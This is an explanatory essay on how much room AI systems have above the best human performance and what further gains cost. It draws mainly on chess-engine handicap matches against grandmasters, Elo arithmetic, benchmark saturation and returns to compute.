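# Room above the best human: how far AI systems can go past top human performance, and what each further gain costs

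## What room above the best human means and how it is measured

An AI system that matches the strongest human at a task may be close to the best performance the task allows, or it may still have a great deal of room to improve. Noughts and crosses leaves no room, because people can play it perfectly after a little practice. There was much more room in chess, where programs have kept improving since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

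The blogger Scott Alexander raised this question about forecasting in August 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* AI systems that predict events such as elections and wars have become nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters, and they are improving quickly. Alexander expects one of two patterns within a year or two. If the best humans are already near the limit of how predictable world events are, AI will level off at their accuracy or slightly above it. He gives about a 70% chance to the other outcome, in which AI keeps improving until it is far better than they are.

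Arguments about room above the best human often conflate three separate questions: how much room there is, how much each further gain costs, and how much a gain matters in practice. A task may have enormous room for gains that are too expensive to achieve, or little room in which every gain is valuable. Alexander guesses that the best possible forecaster would improve on a prediction-market price by only 4 to 12 percentage points, but he would welcome that improvement. In chess, a human playing an engine on even terms already loses, so further gains in engine strength make no difference to the result.

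### Ceilings and perfect play

The best human level is the performance of the strongest human, or human team, at a task under stated conditions. Writers disagree about how far this is above the average human level. The conditions must be stated because changing them can change the benchmark. For example, the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), rates a game involving a player of 2400 or higher only if each side has at least 120 minutes for 60 moves. Such a player's rating therefore describes slow play, and the same person playing five-minute games would set a different benchmark.

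Room above human level is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling, which is the best performance possible at the task. The rules, chance, or missing information may set the ceiling. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so a forecaster who is right half the time has reached the ceiling, even though that score looks poor.

In games such as chess, Go and checkers, the ceiling is perfect play, which means never making a move that worsens the result a position would have if neither side made mistakes. For example, a perfect player never loses from a position that is a draw with correct play. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the word "optimal" for this level and gives computer checkers as of 2007 as its example. A player can meet this definition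 without setting problems that a fallible opponent will get wrong, so two perfect players could differ in how often they beat the same human from a drawn position.

### What a step costs

Returns to compute are the gain in performance from multiplying the computation used by a fixed factor, usually two or ten. If each doubling adds the same amount to a score, ten such gains require 2^10, or 1,024, times the original computation. On a chart with compute in powers of ten along the horizontal axis, these gains form a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

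Developers can spend the computation on training or on thinking. Training compute goes into building a system before anyone uses it. Thinking compute goes into each move or answer, so developers spend it again on every question. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives a current example. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at several effort levels, which change the thinking compute but not the trained model. At maximum effort it scored one point below OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the firm's index of general ability, and cost $0.72 a task against Astra's $3.26. It also scored five points above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol for 64% less money. The task alone evidently doesn't determine the cost of reaching a given level. That cost falls as developers train better models, and the dollar figure also falls when a company cuts its prices.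 OpenAI had halved its prices a week earlier.

OpenAI's older o3 model is an extreme example of using thinking compute to raise a score, in this case on ARC-AGI, a test of visual logic puzzles. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a post on the forum LessWrong, o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 a puzzle, and scored 87.5%. An average paid online worker scores about 64%, and a person costs about $5 a puzzle. The post proposes treating strength and effort as separate axes. This seems right, because reporting only that o3 beat the average worker would leave out that it cost about 600 times as much.

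Extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older model, on the same set of hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems (13%), and together they solved eight (17%) because they did not solve all the same ones. Doubling the thinking compute added two problems, but only if a success in either run counts. A user with two different answers and no answer key would have had to choose between them.

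A performance curve can flatten as compute rises because the ceiling is near. It can also flatten because the method has reached its own limit far below the ceiling, where a different method would keep improving, or because of the scale used to measure performance.

### The Elo scale

Much of the evidence on games comes in Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. On this scale the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. If the stronger player leads by d points, then

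expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 200 gives 1/1.316, or 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. FIDE's official table has 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92 because it is based on the bell curve, which differs slightly from the formula at wide gaps. For a lead of d points, the formula makes the stronger player's expected score 10^(d/400) times the weaker player's, so every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

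The formula uses only the rating difference d, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. FIDE's regulations describe the scale as arbitrary. Ratings therefore compare players within a pool of people or programs who have played one another, and no number on the scale marks perfect play. A rating of 2800 doesn't show whether a player is 100 or 2,000 points short of perfection.

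Subtracting ratings from two different pools is risky for the same reason. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives 2882 as the highest rating any human has held, by Magnus Carlsen, and more than 3600 for the best chess engines. Under the formula, that gap of about 720 points gives the engine an expected score of 98%. But Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and the engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the 98% is a rough guide at best.

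The scale also can't measure the gap between two players when one wins every game. FIDE calls the rating difference at a 100% score "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800. Frequent draws, by contrast, shrink the rating gaps between players near the top.

### How a small edge wins long games

Alexander remarks in passing that if top humans were 99% of the way to optimal chess and machines 99.9%, the machines might still win every time. An invented game shows how that can happen.

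In a simple game, two players make 100 moves each. A good move earns 100 points, a slip earns 90, and the higher total wins. Player A slips at random on one move in ten and averages 99 points a move. Player B slips at random on one move in a hundred and averages 99.9. On any single move, there is an 89% chance that both earn the same score, so a spectator would struggle to tell them apart. After ten moves, B is ahead in 61% of games, tied in 35% and behind in 4%. After 100 moves, B is ahead in 99.8% of games.

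B's lead in the hundred-move game is equivalent to about 1,200 Elo points. If the game is shortened to ten moves, the lead drops to about 230, even though neither player's skill has changed. A rating gap therefore depends on both the size of the edge and how many chances the game offers for it to add up.

B plays 100 moves without a mistake in 37% of games. Against a perfect player, B draws those games and loses the rest, so the perfect player scores 82%, which puts it about 260 Elo points above B. Player A is within 1% of the ceiling in points per move, yet almost always loses to B. This example is simpler than real games, where mistakes vary in size and cluster in difficult positions, and many are too small to turn a draw into a loss.

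### Handicaps, known optima and records

A handicap, or odds, is material or moves that the stronger player gives up to make the contest even. It still works when one side wins every level game, because the organisers can raise the handicap until the weaker side starts scoring again. For this reason, Alexander uses handicaps as a more objective measure than wins of the distance between people and machines.

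The result of a handicap game depends on the weaknesses of the receiver as well as the skill of the giver. After giving up enough material, the stronger side starts from a position that is lost against correct replies. No move can worsen the theoretical result from there, so perfect play in the strict sense gives no basis for choosing one move over another. To win, a program needs some tendency to steer towards positions where this particular opponent will go wrong, which the definition of perfect play doesn't include. A program built for level games may therefore do worse at odds than its strength would suggest. People are not obviously good at estimating the distance to perfect play unaided. Arbital quotes a remark from Go, where the handicap is a number of extra stones, that the top players had thought themselves one or two stones below God, and after playing the program AlphaGo thought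 it was more like three or four.

Where researchers have computed perfect play, they can check each move against it and count the mistakes instead of estimating. This count is exact, but it misses some differences in skill. In a position where every legal move draws, a beginner gets the same full credit as an expert who chooses the line that is hardest for the opponent to defend.

For games that nobody has solved, researchers usually compare players' moves with those of a very strong program instead. Stafford describes work by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020), who took 125 years of professional chess tournaments and calculated how often the players' moves matched the choice of Stockfish, a leading engine. The share rises steadily with the players' year of birth, and faster for those born after about 1980, who could learn with strong engines at home. This share measures agreement with Stockfish,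 so finding a better move than the engine's would lower a player's score.

Mathematics and program optimisation have no opponent, so the natural comparison is with the best result anyone has found so far. An improvement proves that there was room above the old record, but it doesn't show how much remains or how hard people had tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi relays OpenAI's estimate that the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. He notes that two other models have since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, and he suspects that often the main obstacle was that nobody had asked. Failures are also easy to overlook. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said it had not spent much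 on each one and could use much more thinking compute.

### Tests that stop at full marks

Most AI benchmarks have a fixed set of questions and an answer key, which makes them poorly suited to finding room above human level. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example because models saturated it so quickly. Mathematicians wrote its problems for Epoch AI, many after weeks of their own research. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model may use up to a million tokens per problem and gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise.

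The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems, so even a far more capable successor could raise the score by only one problem.

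A full score also doesn't mean exactly human level, because the problems cover so many branches of mathematics that probably no single person could solve them all. A model that solves 40 of the 41 may well exceed any individual in breadth. The test is limited to problems that its authors could collectively pose and answer, so the score can't measure how far a model could go beyond that.

The answer key also has to be right, because a solver that answers correctly loses the point if the key is wrong. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers; in Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven. When two systems score near the maximum, a few errors in the key can affect their scores more than any real difference in ability.

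Grading by human judges has a similar problem. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines grandmasters in 1970 grading the moves of early chess programs. He argues that this method would have worked for decades but failed in the late 1990s, when the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer reliably the ones that won. Similarly, a medical system that spots a cancer no doctor can see on the scan would be marked wrong against the doctors' labels, unless someone checked on the patient a year later. Head-to-head play avoids this problem because a stronger program can always show its strength by beating the previous one.

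Some newer tests avoid the cap by asking for things that no human has done. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check the proof. Astra, which had a near-perfect score on Tier 4, solved two of the 68.

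Another way is to use a finer measure than right or wrong, such as the number of actions taken to solve a puzzle. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, which leaves the percentage almost no room to rise. Astra also used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than people did. It achieved the 99.9% score with a proprietary layer of supporting software, and the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's neutral set-up.

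## Chess: how large a handicap engines can give strong players

In the nineteenth century, chess masters who played amateurs for money often gave them a handicap by starting without one of their own pawns or pieces. The custom faded among humans, but engine developers revived it once grandmasters could no longer compete without one. The break-even handicap, at which human and engine each score half the points, was about a pawn in 2007. It is now about a knight for a strong grandmaster with plenty of time, and more than a rook in fast games.

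In textbooks, a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Players earn the titles of FIDE master, international master and grandmaster at ratings of roughly 2300, 2400 and 2500.

Much of the evidence comes from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engines Rybka and Komodo and now tunes the handicap versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero. He is the best-informed source but has a stake in the results, though anyone can replay most of the games.

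### From a pawn to a knight

In March 2007 Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each without a different pawn, and won 5.5–2.5. *The Dzindzi* (Kaufman, 2008) describes how Kaufman's team then raised the handicap. Rybka beat Joel Benjamin 4.5–3.5 while alternating colours, and drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili while playing Black in every game. The team then tried "pawn and move", in which the engine plays Black without the pawn that shields its king, a handicap Kaufman values at about 1.5 pawns. In July 2008 Rybka beat Dzindzichashvili 2.5–1.5 on those terms in a four-game match, with 30 minutes a side plus 20 seconds a move.

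Two months later Rybka played a stronger opponent at a slower pace. Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world with a rating of 2705, had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. According to Kaufman (2008), in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, Milov won the eight-game match 4.5–3.5. In two games his only advantage was the white pieces, and he lost one and drew the other. Rybka gave him pawn and move in two games and the "exchange" in four, in which Rybka gave up a rook and Milov a knight. Milov won two of these six games and drew four. Kaufman concluded that pawn and move had been too large a handicap for Rybka to give an elite player with that much time.

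The handicaps were much the same eight years later, in 2016, when Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Komodo gave him pawn and move in the first game, a pawn in the second, the exchange in the third, and four free moves in the fourth. The first three games were draws, and Komodo won the fourth.

A knight looked like too large a handicap for engines to give strong players. Rybka lost all four of its knight-odds games against a FIDE master in 2008, and Komodo lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020. In March 2024 David Navara beat an early version of Leela's knight-odds bot 7–3. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara had prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand. His rules were to keep his king safe, exchange queens, keep the position quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. He won both games at five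 minutes plus three seconds a move, then shortened the time limit to give Leela more of a chance. In the two fastest games, at three minutes plus one second a move, he scored only half a point.

### How the odds bots work

An ordinary engine chooses its move as if the opponent will find the best reply. When the engine is a knight down, every line loses against best play, and it rejects a trap as soon as its search finds the refutation, even if nine in ten grandmasters would miss it. Kaufman noticed a related fault in the Milov match, where Rybka tended to block the position when it was behind in material. This made a draw more likely but gave Milov time to build an attack.

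The first remedy was a setting called contempt, which made Rybka avoid draws in the Dzindzichashvili match unless its position was at least 0.6 of a pawn worse. Leela's version goes further by shifting its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss in each position towards what they would be against a weaker player. This makes Leela rate complicated positions higher and simple ones lower. Sadler observes that in odds games playing the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela would often sacrifice a pawn or two on top of the missing knight.

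Contempt worked at knight odds but not at much larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops, which the network seemed to treat as still on the board. The developers therefore trained a separate network on games in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces. A commenter on the post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds that the new network's training opponents were Maia networks, which imitate human moves. The post itself compares playing against the new network to playing while tired.

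The search needed changing too. The same commenter says that earlier versions got worse at giving odds when they examined more than about 1,000 positions a move, because the deeper search found refutations of the bot's own best ideas. The developers have since added contempt to the search itself. They have also made the bot search more positions once its own position is no longer objectively lost, because ordinary strong play is useful again at that point.

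The Leela bot's results at knight odds improved sharply. In December 2024 it played Awonder Liang, who was rated 2687. According to Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Liang was the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine. Leela won six games, drew seven and lost one. All six wins came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move.

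Nakamura then lost 14–2 at knight odds in May 2025, at the same fast pace. He still did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players from the world's top 50 had scored 4%, without a win, in 80 earlier games against that version. Nakamura expected a rook to be enough, but about eight weeks later he lost at rook odds too. Kaufman (2025) gives the score in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* as 9.5–4.5, although Nakamura had the white pieces in eight of the fourteen games.

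### Rook odds at a classical time limit

Casual online games probably overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while losers keep trying, and that many people copy Leela's quick pace. An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 removed most of these problems. Kaufman reports in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* that 19 players met at a chess club, with prize money for wins and draws. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed, mostly on one home computer that played up to 12 games at once.

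Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. The 17 players who received these odds were rated from 1900 to 2463 and included two international masters and three FIDE masters. Twelve of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old, so their ratings may have lagged behind their strength.

Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points under the Elo formula. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela, playing without a rook, had a performance rating of 2321, about the level of a FIDE master. With only 31 games, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 2220 to 2460.

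Against the nine titled players, Leela scored nine wins, five draws and three losses, for a higher performance rating of 2417. Kaufman says the odds bots normally perform better against stronger players. Their settings suit an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so if the opening goes badly, Leela will often allow a draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

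Kaufman also checked the humans' moves with Lichess's accuracy score, which uses Stockfish's evaluations. Nobody won with less than 97%. Some players drew with as much as 94%, and some lost with 90–92%. The winners simplified into endgames where their extra material was enough to win. The losers mostly made mistakes in deep, complicated positions that a master could usually work out with enough time.

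Too few games were played at the other handicaps to support firm conclusions. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the top-rated international master. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743, though three of those games were against 12- and 13-year-olds whom Kaufman considers underrated.

Kaufman estimates that a classical match would be fair for a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds figure follows the titled players' results more closely than the whole field's. The knight-odds figure depends mainly on his prior beliefs and has little classical evidence behind it, since neither knight-odds opponent in Jerusalem was rated near 2600. He adds about 100 points to both figures if each side has 45 minutes instead of 90, or if the pieces start on shuffled squares, which makes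 the human's opening knowledge less useful.

Kaufman also revised the values of the handicaps. If removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, he values a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. He argues that the textbook values describe endgames. A rook starts the game shut in a corner, so its absence matters less at first.

### What the human's clock changes

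Between February 2025 and the Jerusalem report, the rook-odds bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most games were played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. The opponents' average rating was 2714, which gives the bot a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points higher than its performance rating in Jerusalem with the same handicap and the same network.

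Kaufman's rule of thumb for human players, that tripling a player's time adds roughly 200 Elo points, accounts for nearly all of this gap. Over 60 moves, the Jerusalem limit gives a player 120 minutes and the blitz limit gives five. That 24-fold increase is almost three triplings, which should add about 580 points. Kaufman puts the usual difference between fast and slow chess at about 500 points and suggests that handicaps widen it. His suggestion is less certain, because the gap falls to about 490 points if only the titled players' result from Jerusalem is counted.

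Almost all the extra time benefits the human, since Leela moves quickly whatever the limit. The human also has a simpler task than in a level game, because a player who starts a rook ahead is already winning and only needs to avoid losing the advantage. Extra time to check for traps helps them do that. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone who can beat the bot at knight odds in slow play has a "fair time control" at some faster speed. In early 2024 the bot performed at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In bullet, at one minute plus one second a move, it won 178 games, drew two and lost none.

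One extra second per move seems to have made a large difference in the queen-for-knight challenge of early 2026. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, a handicap of about five pawns on Kaufman's scale. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at three minutes a side Leela was scoring over 86% after 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and over 70 moves the added seconds give a player 39% more time. Leela's performance fell by over 100 Elo points, though the players had also gained experience by then.

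Even so, only one player won the prize. Jeffery Xiong, who has been rated above 2700 in FIDE blitz, scored 20–14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32, and nobody else came close, including several grandmasters. Kaufman (2026) doesn't think this would carry over to slow games, and wrote in the forum discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* that a strong grandmaster at three minutes plus one second per move plays about as well as a 2200 player with half an hour. Another challenge, at two-knight odds, opened on 21 March 2026.

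### Perfect play and play fitted to an opponent

Stockfish is stronger than the odds bots at ordinary chess but weaker at giving odds, so playing close to perfectly and beating a particular kind of opponent must be different abilities.

They differ most clearly in lost positions. Kaufman discusses one in which Black can either give up a rook, after which any competent opponent wins, or make a king move that allows a brilliant forced mate. Both moves lose against perfect play. He would choose the king move, because a grandmaster might well miss the mate, and a 1% chance of escape is better than 0.001%. The odds bots are good at this kind of choice.

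However, some of what the bots have learned is useful against any opponent. Kaufman disagreed with a forum member who described their play as trickery that would fail against other engines. He argued that a side that is behind should always avoid even exchanges, because being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. In his tests against a program that imitates humans, the odds bots were far better at giving odds than any normal engine. He thinks they are also better against traditional engines, by a smaller margin, but he gives no figures.

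A program tuned to one kind of opponent is less suited to others. In the thread below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, Pablo Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was about 2080, described his own 14 blitz games against the rook-odds bot. He won none but drew five, two of them by locking the pawns together and moving his king back and forth until the game was a draw. Nakamura, who is much stronger, also drew five of his 14 games. The handicap an engine can give may therefore be smaller against players who are content with a draw than against those trying to win.

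### Does a handicap measure distance to perfect play?

In a post on forecasting in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the current break-even handicap at 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns to estimate how far the best humans fall short of perfect play, reasoning that progress has slowed only a little and may continue. He doesn't specify a time limit, although the break-even handicap depends heavily on it.

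In slow chess, a 2.4-pawn handicap is plausibly about right for an elite grandmaster and slightly high for the very best. Kaufman's estimates that a three-pawn handicap is fair for a player rated 2600 and a four-pawn handicap for one rated 2400 imply about 200 Elo points per pawn. If that rate holds for stronger players, 2.4 pawns would be fair for a player rated about 2720, and Carlsen at his peak of 2882 would need only about 1.6. In 2008 Kaufman valued pawn and move at 500 points for a 2700-rated player, or 333 per pawn. At that rate, Carlsen would need about 2.2 pawns. Nobody has tested either extrapolation in classical games against players of that strength.

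That figure is far too low for blitz, where Leela gives top-50 players a rook, a handicap of about four pawns, and still scores 75%. At bullet speed, Nakamura drew a match in which Leela started without its queen, a handicap of eight pawns.

Humans play further from perfectly when they have less time to think, so the differences between time limits don't by themselves discredit the measure. A more serious problem is that the handicap can grow without any engine getting closer to perfect play. Leela lost 7–3 to Navara at knight odds in March 2024, then beat Nakamura 14–2 in May 2025. The opponents and hardware differed, but much of the improvement came from training and search designed for play against fallible opponents. Alexander's trend in pawns therefore combines general progress in engine strength with specialised progress in giving odds.

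A player who starts a rook ahead has a theoretical win, so every draw or loss from there includes at least one human error that changed the result. But the size of those errors, measured in pawns, depends on how well the engine provokes them. A perfect player with no preference among losing moves might do worse at rook odds than Leela does, and a program that studied one opponent's past games might do better.

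The remaining room for improvement lies in that second possibility. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that adapting to individual players and searching more deeply would bring a moderate improvement. Kaufman expects the odds bots to improve much faster than engines can in standard chess, although by December 2025 the network for rook odds had gone a year without a better replacement. Alexander relays a guess from the AI model Claude Fable that the advantage over grandmasters will level off at three to five pawns, and that no engine will ever beat them at queen odds. Nakamura's drawn bullet match suggests that the claim about queen odds, at least, holds only for slower games.

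## Chess: what more compute buys and where the ceiling lies

Chess engines still get stronger with more computation, but each doubling adds less than the last. For the engine Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions searched per move added about 300 Elo points at 2,000 positions and 79 points at 2 million. Draws account for part of this decline, because strong engines now draw nearly every game they play against each other from a level position. Draws also make it hard to tell how far engines are from perfect play. Estimates of a perfect player's rating range from 3475 to about 10,000, and the rating depends partly on which kind of perfect player one means.

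### How search turns compute into strength

An engine combines an evaluation function, which scores how good any position looks, with a search of possible moves. The search tries each legal move, each reply to it and so on to a chosen depth, then scores the positions it reaches. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Even a crude evaluation can support strong play this way, because a threat it misses usually shows up on the board a few moves later.

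Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 35. Searching five plies ahead means examining about 52 million positions. Stockfish's developers say their engine can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At that speed, five plies would take a tenth of a second, ten would take 64 days, and twelve would take more than 200 years.

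Engines search much deeper than this by skipping most of the possibilities. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains the basic method, alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees it a score of 3, then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move holds it to 2. It can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because they could only lower that move's score. This shortcut never changes the result, and at best it cuts the multiplier from about 35 to its square root, about 6.

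Modern engines also search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them, which brings the multiplier below 2 but can cause mistakes. In deep searches by Stockfish 15.1, the multiplier is about 1.5, according to its documentation, and the engine sometimes misses a short forced mate that a plain search would have found. Doubling the compute adds a fifth of a ply when the multiplier is 35 and 1.7 plies when it is 1.5.

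### The gain from each doubling

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, measured the value of search depth by playing versions of Belle against each other. Regan reports that each extra ply gained about 200 Elo points, but a follow-up with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven plies. By 1990 researchers disagreed about how far deeper search could take chess machines. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, whose machine evolved into Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 at a depth of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue's performance fell between the two predictions.

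Houdini 3, an engine from about 2013, provides a more detailed series. In each match the engine played a copy of itself that could search only half as many positions a move. These are six of the eleven results:

| Positions per move | Elo gain from doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
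| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, gives a rule of thumb for these gains:

Elo gain from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

Here N is the number of positions per move. For N = 128,000, ln N is about 11.8 and the rule gives 131 points, close to the measured 136.

The rule also works at much higher speeds in at least one case. *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a forum thread, includes results from John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby. Stockfish 11, searching 537 million positions a move, played 648 games against a copy of itself searching half as many. The side searching more scored 56.4%, a gain of 45 Elo points with a margin of error of about 13, compared with the 48 that Laskos's rule predicts.

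Other engines show the same decline. *Doubling of time control* reports matches of 3,000 games in which Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points from the first doubling of its time and 51 from the eighth. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the LessWrong writer hippke found a sharper decline for Stockfish 8. Halving its time from 90 seconds to 45 lowered its rating by only 14 points, compared with the usual forum estimate of about 70. That match had only 100 games, too few to distinguish 14 points from zero. Later matches in the series, with 1,000 games each, confirmed that each halving lowered the rating much more at low compute.

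These results are for extra time or positions. Extra processors help less, because engines can't divide a search among them perfectly. In older tests by Stockfish's developers, with about a minute for each side, the engine gained 218 points from eight times the thinking time, or 73 per doubling, and 179 points from running on eight processor threads for the original time. People seem to benefit more from extra time than engines do at these speeds. Kaufman's rule of thumb for human players is 200 points for tripling the time, which is about 126 per doubling.

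### How draws compress the ratings

Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but scores only 58.5 points out of 100. The Elo formula turns that score into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(58.5/41.5), or about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the score is 19 out of 21 and the lead is 400 × log₁₀(19/2), or about 390 Elo points.

The 60-point figure is the right one for predicting the score of the next match, because the 390-point figure describes only the games that somebody wins. When engines have more time, they make fewer losing mistakes, so more games are drawn and the ordinary Elo gap shrinks, even if the better engine still wins the same share of the games that aren't drawn.

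Draws also greatly reduce the measured Elo lead in real tests. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 fast games between Stockfish 18 and other engines. Stockfish won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398. Its lead over the field is 98 Elo points when draws are counted and 320 when they are excluded.

Testers reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side has an advantage of about one pawn. On Stockfish's current scale, a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, and testers score the two games as a pair. If both engines win with the better side, the pair is tied. A stronger engine may win the pair by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one.

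Stockfish's developers compared versions 17 and 14 from ordinary and unbalanced openings, in matches of 71,680 games. They reported the lead both in Elo and as 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost, with a 2–0 result counting double. They then gave Stockfish 14 extra time. The last two columns show how much each doubling of its time reduced Stockfish 17's lead, averaged over the first two doublings.

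| Openings | Time per side | Lead in Elo | Lead on pair measure | Doubling, in Elo | Doubling, on pair measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 seconds | 108 | 155 | 49 | 66 |
| Ordinary | 60 seconds | 72 | 205 | 26 | 52 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 185 | 62 | 72 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 221 | 38 | 61 |

(Each side also had a small increment per move, a hundredth of its starting time.)

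With ordinary openings, Stockfish 17's Elo lead over the older version fell by a third when both engines had six times as long to play. But Stockfish 17 was more dominant in the slower games, winning 103 game pairs for every pair it lost, compared with 31 in the faster games.

Doubling the time also helps less in the slower games on either measure, so diminishing returns are partly real, but they look much worse in Elo. Going from ten seconds to sixty cuts the Elo gain from a doubling by 46% with ordinary openings and 39% with unbalanced ones. On the pair measure, the gain falls by only 21% and 15%. More than half of the apparent decline in these tests therefore comes from the way Elo treats draws.

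The rating gap between chess engines depends heavily on the starting position. Kominek compared two groups of strong engines from 324 starting positions, in which the kings and rooks stand on their usual squares and the other pieces are shuffled. The gap between the same two groups ranged from 84 to 245 points. The standard chess position had the third-highest draw rate and was the third-worst at separating the engines. A position can separate them well without favouring one side much. In the position with the largest gap, White's advantage was only about a third of a pawn, and engines drew 52% of the games.

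Draws may also hide a slowdown in Stockfish's development. According to Stockfish's announcements, version 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15 and won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. Version 17 gained up to 46 points, with a win-loss ratio for pairs of up to 4.5. Version 18 gained 46 points with a ratio of four, and version 19, the latest, gained 44 points with a ratio of just over three. The Elo gains are almost identical, while the pair ratios fall sharply. But most of these figures are best results, and the announcements don't establish that the test conditions stayed the same.

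### Better software on the same hardware

Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's level, about 2850, on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. He estimates that better software lets modern programs use 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the programs of the time needed to play equally well. He simulated the old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search, but he let it use more memory than some of those machines could have had.

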